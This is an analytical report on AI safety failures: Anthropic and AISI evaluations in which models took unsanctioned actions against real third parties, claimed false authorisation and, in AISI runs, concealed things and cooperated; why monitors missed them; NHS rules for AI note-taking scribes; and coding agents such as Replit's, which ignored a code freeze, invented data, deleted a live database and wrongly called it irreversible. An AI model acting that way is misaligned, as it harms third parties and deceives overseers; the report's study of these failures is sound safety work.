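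Anthropic also replayed two moments early in the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but it was about as likely as before to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. This suggests that accurate information about the environment would have helped only if it had been very explicit.

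Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring now than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have had later chances to stop, but an evaluator could not have counted on them.

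Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. Other AI models graded most of the answers, the replays started from runs that had already gone wrong, and small changes in wording altered what the models said about themselves. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

A training decision by Anthropic may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out these exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. Irregular and AISI could not have corrected this with a better test environment.

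AISI's results also suggest that the model mattered. All seven models had internet access, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

The September assessment may be too mild. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between agents in its four incidents, and counted this in the models' favour. AISI's agents tried to conceal things and cooperated with each other, but Anthropic had not yet assessed those transcripts.

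Some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely for Anthropic's September account, since a company seeking publicity would have little reason to disclose that it had dropped safety exercises because they made its model less convenient.

The people who set up the tests still share responsibility. Anthropic still believes, almost certainly correctly, that its incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. The incidents required both an open connection and a model that would use it against third parties. Evaluators can more usefully work on the connection, because they can close it in an afternoon and check it before each run. Developers must also work on the model, since customers will deliberately connect it to real systems. In simulated versions of the exercise, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos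 5.1, still took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and the models were correct when they called the environment fake.

An independent investigation could help settle how much each cause contributed. METR agreed in September to examine Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It appears to have published no findings by early December. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says such an inquiry should establish, among other things, what drove the behaviour, how training produced it, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

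METR's other recent work on Anthropic does not answer these questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

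### Why rules for internal agents missed outside tests

From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also monitored the coding agents that its own staff used and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Blocking outgoing traffic by default in Irregular's environment would probably have prevented the later incidents.

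One reason is that both organisations had protected themselves from the agents but had done much less to protect everyone else. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure, from which Claude could not reach customer data or the company's sensitive systems. AISI also isolated its agents from the rest of its network, and none of them tried to break through that isolation. A simulated network with nothing valuable in it looks harmless if the only risk considered is theft by an intruder.

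The frontier safety frameworks did not fill this gap, because they focus on catastrophic harm and treat evaluations mainly as a way to measure danger. A company that uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release has to run that test before it knows whether the model is safe. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the broader point that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that the practices for managing them have not kept up.

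The gap was easier to overlook because Irregular built the environment while Anthropic wrote the statement that it had no internet access. Either company could have checked the connection, and Anthropic says both could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The new rules assign responsibility more clearly by having the evaluator verify the set-up before each run, though Anthropic would be wise to ask for the results.

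AISI ran its tests without a partner. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except those on simulated networks, where it made an exception for the sake of realism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Such an exception needs an expiry date, or at least a review whenever a more capable model arrives.

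The developers also could not simply have left their ordinary safeguards on. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but near the start, because the exercise itself is an attack. A second safeguard, which checks a coding agent's actions one at a time, would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because that safeguard is instructed to allow capture-the-flag exercises. A monitor needs a list of the machines in the exercise to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, and the people who built the exercise have to supply that list.

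## AI note-taking in the English health service

In health care, English law requires both the company that builds a digital tool and the organisation that uses it to look for hazards. This is meant to prevent gaps like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

The ambient scribe, one of the newest tools under these rules, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a sponsored study in which scribes gave clinicians 23.5% more time in direct contact with patients and shortened appointments by 8.2%. NHS organisations have been instructed to introduce the scribes "at pace".

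### Two standards for one tool

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the tool. Both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* Each party needs a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, and each keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case.

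The manufacturer writes one safety case per product and can give it to every customer. The deployer has to write its own, even if another hospital has already assessed the same product, because it must consider how the tool could cause harm in its own clinics. A hospital must not buy a tool without the manufacturer's safety case or use it without its own, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*.

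NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) dates the current version of DCB0160 to June 2018. Critics in Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) object that the standards suit predictable software with fixed logic. A scribe's supplier can change the underlying model at any time, which may change the notes. DCB0160 requires deployers to consider the risks of updates, but they can do so only if they know an update has happened. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial scribes for *One note in three* (2026) and could not get a version number for any of them.

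### What a hospital must do before and after it adopts a scribe

The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, from January 2026, applies the two standards to scribes. A hospital first appoints a clinical safety officer, assesses the risks locally and asks the supplier for its safety case and error rates. The hazards NHS England lists include patients' strong regional accents and speech disorders, as well as how staff use the scribe. Many scribes accept instructions in ordinary language, so a doctor could ask what she forgot to check, and the scribe would then be giving clinical advice that nobody has assessed.

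An AI scribe must connect to the hospital's electronic patient records. Without that connection, staff copy the note from one window to another and may paste it into the wrong patient's record. This hazard exists however well the scribe writes, and the supplier cannot remove it alone.

Pilots may last up to four months and must still meet the safety requirements. Without a time limit, a trial could easily become permanent use that nobody had properly assessed. NHS England had reason to be firm because, according to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, it had warned in June 2025 that companies were marketing scribes that did not meet NHS standards.

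Clinicians must review every note before anyone acts on it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that they must do so soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and that they are accountable for what goes into the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the note too. Clinicians may decide not to use a scribe at all, for example in a very sensitive conversation.

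The hospital must then monitor the scribe with data that it collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer, whose data may be incomplete. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that relied on the vendor for data on how much doctors had edited each note. Because of technical problems, they got this figure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Hospitals can also use complaints from staff. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from users at a large American health system and found that errors about medication and treatment stood out.

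NHS England allows hospitals to delete the recording once a clinician has signed off the note, unless they need it to monitor the AI scribe. Deleting every recording protects patients' privacy, but auditors can no longer find out what the scribe left out. Keeping a small sample of recordings for a fixed time would be sensible.

NHS England also runs a national registry of suppliers, which opened in January 2026. Pharmacy Business' *NHS wants doctors to use AI notetaking tools during consultations* reported 19 suppliers on it. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete and does not endorse any of them. The registry saves hospitals from collecting the documents, but hospital staff still have to read them.

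Whether AI scribes are legally medical devices is unsettled. Under NHS England's guidance, a scribe that summarises consultations is probably a medical device, and suppliers on the registry must hold at least the lowest class of device registration. But Fox and colleagues report that the regulator, the MHRA, decided in 2026 that such a scribe is not a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary. If so, the lighter regulation relies on clinicians reviewing summaries effectively.

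### A hazard-log entry for a missing "not"

Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that penicillin is not safe for her because her throat swelled the last time she took it, and the AI scribe leaves out the "not". A week later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes penicillin. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a similar error in a simulation, where a scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

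The safety officer looks up the hazard's rating in a matrix, with severity across the top. A safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* prints it:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

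A risk rated 1 is acceptable. A risk rated 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, and one rated 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The hospital must reduce any risk rated 4 or 5.

A severe allergic reaction could kill the patient. One death counts as major and several as catastrophic, so the severity is major. To judge the likelihood, the officer has to consider a chain of events in which the scribe makes the error, the first doctor misses it, the second relies on the note, and the patient reacts badly. A likelihood of "medium", which the matrix defines as "possible", seems reasonable before any controls. The hazard therefore starts with a risk rating of 3.

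The obvious control is for the doctor to review the note. If this lowers the likelihood to "low", meaning that the harm could occur but usually will not, a major harm still rates 3. The hospital may then stop there only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

But the hospital can do more with little effort. Before the patient leaves, the doctor could read the allergy back in a short spoken check like those surgical teams use. The doctor could then enter it by hand in the record's allergy field, which the scribe has no permission to change and which the prescribing software checks. With these controls, the officer could argue for "very low" and a rating of 2.

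| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note describes a drug as safe for a patient who is allergic to it |
| Causes | The scribe drops "not"; noise, accent or several people talking |
| Initial risk | Major, medium: 3 |
| With the doctor's review alone | Major, low: 3 |
| Further controls | Read-back to the patient; allergy entered by hand; automatic check when prescribing |
| Residual risk | Major, very low: 2 |
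| Owner | The clinic's lead doctor |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison of a sample of notes with recordings; new assessment after each update |

The reverse error needs its own entry. If a patient says she is not allergic to a drug and the scribe drops the "not", she will usually just get a second-choice medicine, but occasionally this error could also be dangerous. In one of Fox and colleagues' recordings, a patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

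The matrix works less well for faults that affect many patients at once. If a software update made the scribe drop the word "not" from notes throughout the hospital, several patients could die. The severity would be catastrophic, so the rating would be 4 at low likelihood and 3 at very low likelihood. The officer has to decide whether to treat such errors as separate events or as one fault, and this choice can determine whether the hospital may use the scribe.

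### How often scribes make errors

The likelihood in the log should be based on evidence, but the published error rates are hard to use. Fox and colleagues gave three scribes the same 142 consultations, which were recorded or written for research without real patients. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two further model reviews tried to refute each error found. At least one error survived these reviews in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors and agreed with 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

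The largest group of errors, 111 of 618 findings, concerned allergies and medication. Searching specifically for reversed statements, such as a reported symptom recorded as denied, produced 24 verified findings. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Some errors may be less common in a hospital, because the scribes were given no patient records and often invented a name or a sex. Excluding these errors and invented dates, 24.8% of notes were faulty.

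The error rate also depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. On a subset of one fifth of the notes, the strict review found errors in 28%, but one of the same models found errors in 97% when the researchers told it to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. NHS England tells hospitals to ask suppliers for their error rates, but differences between two suppliers' figures may reflect how they tested their scribes more than how accurate the scribes are.

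Taylor and colleagues had 31 doctors assess 356 notes from their own real appointments. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. The data are from the summer of 2024, the doctors were volunteers, and current AI scribes may be better. But if the 5.3% rate applied in a clinic that sees 40 patients a day, about two notes a day would contain such an error.

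### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Clinician review is the main control in NHS England's guidance, but there is little direct evidence of how well it works. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors a clinician would catch, and they call this the obvious next study.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of documents. While 41% said they correct nearly all documents, 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Doctors in the last group may have a good scribe or simple cases, or they may not be reading closely. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doctors can't report errors they missed.

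In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited. This is not alarming by itself, since the doctors who assessed notes had no concerns about two-thirds of them. The differences between doctors are more worrying. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the scribe's words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty and personal style probably explain part of this, but it would be surprising if all the doctors checked equally carefully.

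There are good reasons to expect automation bias here. The review *For the record* reports that AI-drafted notes read fluently and that reviewers often prefer them, even though they can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment. A doctor may notice a drug she never mentioned, but an omission is harder to spot because she has to remember what the patient said, and by the end of a long clinic she may have forgotten. She may also check less carefully after a hundred good notes, as delegates at an MHRA workshop warned.

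Pharmacy Business reports that scribes save two or three minutes per consultation. If a hospital uses all of those minutes to book more patients, doctors lose the time they need for the review. A hospital that relies on the review in its safety case should therefore reserve some time for it in the clinic's timetable.

Software cannot yet take over this check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers that compared notes with transcripts. They detected added or altered content well but did little better than chance on omissions. A redesigned method did better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. That would be useful as a second check, but it would miss most notes with omissions.

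A more specific instruction than "review every note" might help. Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians first check allergies and medication, recorded examinations that may not have happened, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave aloud, and plans that the scribe has recorded as already carried out. A telephone clinic could put examinations at the top of this list. The hospital could also plant errors in practice notes about invented patients to measure how well its staff catch them. The result would give the safety officer a better basis than a guess for choosing between "low" and "very low".

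### How many tools have a safety case

Many hospitals never reach this choice. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital health tools they used and how many had the two safety cases. The study covers all digital health tools, from record systems to patient apps, not only AI. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A tool used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own safety case.

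In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both safety cases. Across all deployments with usable data, the share was 17.3%, which suggests that organisations with many tools did worse. About 70% of deployments had no documented safety case of either kind. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including a hospital trust with 50 tools, so the standards can be met.

These figures count safety documents and do not measure how safe the tools are. A tool may be safe without a safety case. Having one may not make a tool safe either, since the researchers did not assess the quality of the documents. They know of organisations that changed a few words in a template or adopted another hospital's entire safety case. The counts are also uncertain because hospital trusts disagreed about what to include, with some reporting three tools and one reporting 1,115.

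Many of the tools are old. A council of NHS safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can stay hidden for years. In one case, errors in QRISK2, a widely used risk calculator, produced wrong scores for at least 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016. This is a convincing warning, but it doesn't show that a local safety case would have found the fault. Two of the researchers have businesses providing clinical safety services and might gain from stricter enforcement, although this does not affect what the NHS organisations reported.

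### Why so few organisations comply

The same team looked for the causes in a follow-up study, *Unfit for the future?*, published in BMJ Innovations in August 2026. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, the researchers analysed the written comments in the original replies together with new figures on safety officers. They identified four causes that reinforce each other: organisations misunderstand the standards, lack proper records and oversight, have ineffective procedures for assessing tools, and treat the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone with another post.

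The staffing figures make the last cause plausible. Hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and the comments suggest that the true figure is lower. The earlier study found an average of 107 tools per trust. The two averages come from slightly different groups, but together they imply around 80 tools for each full-time officer, or less than three working days per tool per year. In that time the officer would have to write or revise the safety case, update the hazard log, and deal with incidents and software updates. Officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

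Nobody routinely checks whether organisations comply with the standards. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to enforce them, and they want a proper career path for safety officers. They also recommend assessing tools centrally and managing risks locally because, as EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* says in its summary, some risks depend on how each organisation implements a tool.

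### What to assess once and what to assess at each site

The complaint that local assessment repeats work is largely justified. If a hundred hospitals adopt the same scribe, each hospital's safety officer must record that it sometimes transcribes drug names incorrectly, though none of them knows more about this than the manufacturer. With three days per tool, they will be tempted to copy one another, which leads to the paperwork exercise that Habli and colleagues warned about.

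Individual sites also have difficulty finding faults in the product itself. A clinic using QRISK2 saw only its own patients' scores and would have struggled to tell a wrong score from a right one without examining the software. A central body could test for such faults with far more data.

For scribes, such a body could test every product on the registry with the same recorded consultations, count the errors by one published method, and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes its model. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check their 565 notes. Playing the recordings to the scribes and paying staff would add to this, but the total would probably still be much less than the cost of having every hospital evaluate error rates that it cannot compare. Suppliers would have to disclose their version numbers, which NHS England could make a condition of joining the registry.

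However, a central test would miss much of what goes wrong in a particular clinic. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four scribes in acute care, by Oxford University Hospitals and its partner TheHill, which found that accuracy varied with how the clinic worked, not with which product it used. The British family doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room and when patients had complicated histories. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 American clinicians said they corrected notes partly because the scribe lacked information about the patient. A scribe that does well in a one-to-one appointment may therefore do badly in a children's clinic where a parent, a child and an interpreter all speak.

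Other local hazards arise after the scribe has finished. In the penicillin example, the residual risk depends on whether the prescribing software reads the allergy field, whether the scribe can overwrite that field, and whether the next doctor looks at the field or at the note. Two hospitals with the same scribe could therefore reasonably rate the same hazard differently. A national assessor could find out how often the scribe drops a "not", but would have to visit each hospital to learn what happens after that error.

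Local assessment is therefore worth keeping, but it could be much shorter. The hospital could adopt a national list of the product's hazards, and its officer could spend the three days on who is in the room, where the note goes, who relies on it, and what staff do when the scribe fails. NHS England said in its guidance that example hazard logs and safety cases would appear in early 2026. By May, it was promising them "throughout 2026 and 2027", while hospitals already had instructions to move quickly.

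A template can make copying even easier, so the national version should leave the local part as questions. If an officer copied another hospital's answer to "Who prescribes from this clinic's allergy notes?", it would be obviously wrong. Inspectors should do more than count documents, or hospitals will write them just to satisfy inspectors. They could ask a doctor to show what she does when the scribe gets an allergy wrong, and compare this with the hazard log.

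NHS England may change the division of work. Its consultation on the two standards closed on 11 September 2026. According to HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*, NHS England asked whether to replace them with other risk management standards and whether the existing ones should apply to medical devices, and it planned to propose revisions after the consultation. The government also plans to abolish NHS England, so another body may have to carry out the review's recommendations.

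## Coding agents with access to live systems

A doctor can correct an AI scribe's draft note before anyone relies on it, but a coding agent runs commands as well as writing software, so it can delete a company's data before anyone has read what it is doing. Engineers call the live system that customers use "production" and normally test changes on a separate development copy. A local procedure for a coding agent is largely meant to keep the two separate.

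### The code freeze at SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that uses AI to write software from plain-language descriptions. He was both the deployer and the front-line operator. He was delighted for the first week, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

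Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it still made changes during freezes. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked. This explanation deserves little weight, since a model's account of its own motives can be wrong, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its security tests. The commands could do so much damage because the app used a single database for development and live data. It had never occurred to Lemkin that an app could be set up this way.

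The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. Deployers should therefore keep recovery steps where people can find them without asking the agent that caused the damage.

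On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in such apps. He reported that the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the company soon began giving each app separate development and production databases, at first as a test version. It also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

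Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any changes to the database's structure that could remove data, and applies them only after the user approves. The user can first try the changes on a temporary copy. A user who renames a column but does not confirm the new name when asked will still lose the data in it.

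The separation also took time to reach every app. Under an older system, a copied app was connected to the original's database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

### Amazon's outage and the dispute over its cause

In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and re-create the environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the headline of Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

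Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same mistake could have occurred with any developer tool or manual work. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied a report of a second incident. A spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take.

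The two accounts are compatible. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to carry it out, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon did not say in its statement who or what issued the command. It introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which would be a sensible response to either account.

### A rule in words and a limit in the system

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that the model could disregard. The restriction Replit introduced afterwards is built into the database connection, so it holds even if the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude treats an instruction file as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the software around the model enforces settings regardless of what Claude decides.

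It also matters which piece of software enforces the limit. Tom's Hardware reported that a coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the company PocketOS in April 2026. Railway hosted the database, and its employee Abdelwahab describes the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine and sent Railway's servers a request to delete the storage volume.

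If this deletion had been made on Railway's website, the user could have reversed it within 48 hours. But the agent sent its request directly to the API, which deleted the volume immediately. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment.

A setting in the agent's software that blocked one delete command might not have helped, because the agent could have sent the same request another way. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion however the agent sent it, because Railway's servers check the token on every request. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Abdelwahab's principle is to "make the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast.

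System limits are crude, however. A team can configure a database to block all deletions by an agent, but usually not to distinguish a duplicate record from one a customer will need next week. The team has to rely on written instructions or on a person for such distinctions.

### Writing the procedure and keeping it current

Suppose a small company runs online bookings for dental clinics and uses a coding agent to improve its app. Its procedure might combine five controls:

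| Control | What the company sets up | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | "Never change the live bookings; ask the duty engineer" | The model following it | The model ignores it, or it goes out of date |
| Permission list | A ban on the command that deletes a database | The agent's software | Another command has the same effect |
| Separate environments | A login that opens only the development database | The database | Someone leaves a live password on the machine |
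| Approval prompt | An engineer confirms each release | The engineer's attention | She approves from habit |
| Rollback | Deleted bookings stay recoverable for 48 hours | The storage system | The backups disappear with the data |

The instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that the agent's software loads at the start of a session. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. It also recommends writing instructions that are specific enough to verify, such as "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes". If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either one.

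Anthropic also suggests adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. That works for coding style, but the booking company cannot wait until the agent has deleted data twice. It should base its rules about live data on a hazard analysis done before the agent starts work.

A permission list sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those it must ask about and those it may never take. In Claude Code, the bans override the other two kinds of rule, and they apply even in the mode that switches off approval prompts. A company can store the list with its code and distribute it to every engineer, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. This keeps a record of changes to the list and lets a colleague review each one.

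*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites findings that teams had edited four in five sets of agent instructions after creating them, but that 74% of the directives give no reason. An engineer who finds an unexplained ban on running the nightly job by hand cannot tell whether it still protects anything, so she may delete a rule that is still needed or keep an obsolete one. A short reason and the owner's name next to each safety rule would help.

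*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as configuration. Claude Code has a command that looks for outdated or contradictory instructions and proposes edits for a person to accept or reject. Replit's agent, by contrast, can update its own instruction file as it learns about a project. This is convenient for naming conventions, but a person should review any change the agent makes to a safety rule.

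### How often agents follow instruction files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026, *Do They Do as They Are Told?*) checked instructions from real projects against the code that agents then wrote. They used AI to extract the instructions and to write a small program for each one that tests whether the code follows it. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit (a saved set of changes).

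On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near this average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The average was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex, though the Codex figure is based on only 117 instructions.

These percentages are rough. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had just one, which forces a result of 0% or 100%. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other. A researcher inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. The errors can make agents look either more or less obedient than they are.

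The study also provides little evidence about rules like Lemkin's. The programs inspect saved files, so they cannot check an instruction that leaves no trace there, such as a ban on touching the live database. Only 18 of the 2,053 instructions concerned security. Security rules are uncommon in general. Voria and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 2,300 instruction files, in which 14.5% covered security and 69.9% covered implementation details.

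These results therefore don't show that agents break 40% of safety rules. But if agents ignore many instructions consistently, a team can find most of those instructions by testing each important rule a few times in a development copy. A rule that the agent breaks once in a thousand runs would pass this test, so a rule protecting live data also needs a limit enforced by the system.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that agents complied better, following the files well on benchmark tasks. They also tested their work more thoroughly but did not solve significantly more tasks. The difference in compliance may partly reflect what the researchers measured. According to Voria and colleagues, the benchmark study found that agents used a tool far more often when the file named it, which is easier to achieve than getting them to follow every convention in a real project.

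Compliance may also decline during a session, as it did in one experiment cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* Lemkin had worked with his agent for more than 100 hours when it deleted the database, although nobody has shown that the length of use contributed.

### How often people object to a prompt

An approval prompt moves the decision from the model to the front-line operator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

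Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers weren't told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so engineers may well be more careful with a real database. But the fall within a session is what one would expect from automation bias, which is also a danger for doctors who review AI-drafted notes.

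Anthropic published these results to support "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most prompts. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so having them also review every command would have added very little protection.

The company has a commercial interest in this comparison, because auto mode lets customers run its agents for longer. Its data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of this gap.

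Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is consistent with the experiment if they review fewer and more important decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command, though many rejections are probably about design rather than safety. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams.

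The booking company could similarly drop the prompts for work in the development copy and keep one for each release. That prompt should show how many live bookings the release would change or delete, because an engineer can judge that number more easily than a line of code.

### Teams of agents

Some companies divide a large task among several agents, which may leave no agent checking whether the whole result is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. All agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

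In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the finished program would treat.

Teams built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the estimated improvement over the basic team across all five models. The last column shows how much of that improvement the researchers could attribute to agents testing the complete program, noticing harmful results and trying to fix them.

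| Set-up | Gain in safety score (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work and shared it with all the coders. The document hardly affected how often they tested the program, and the researchers infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious.

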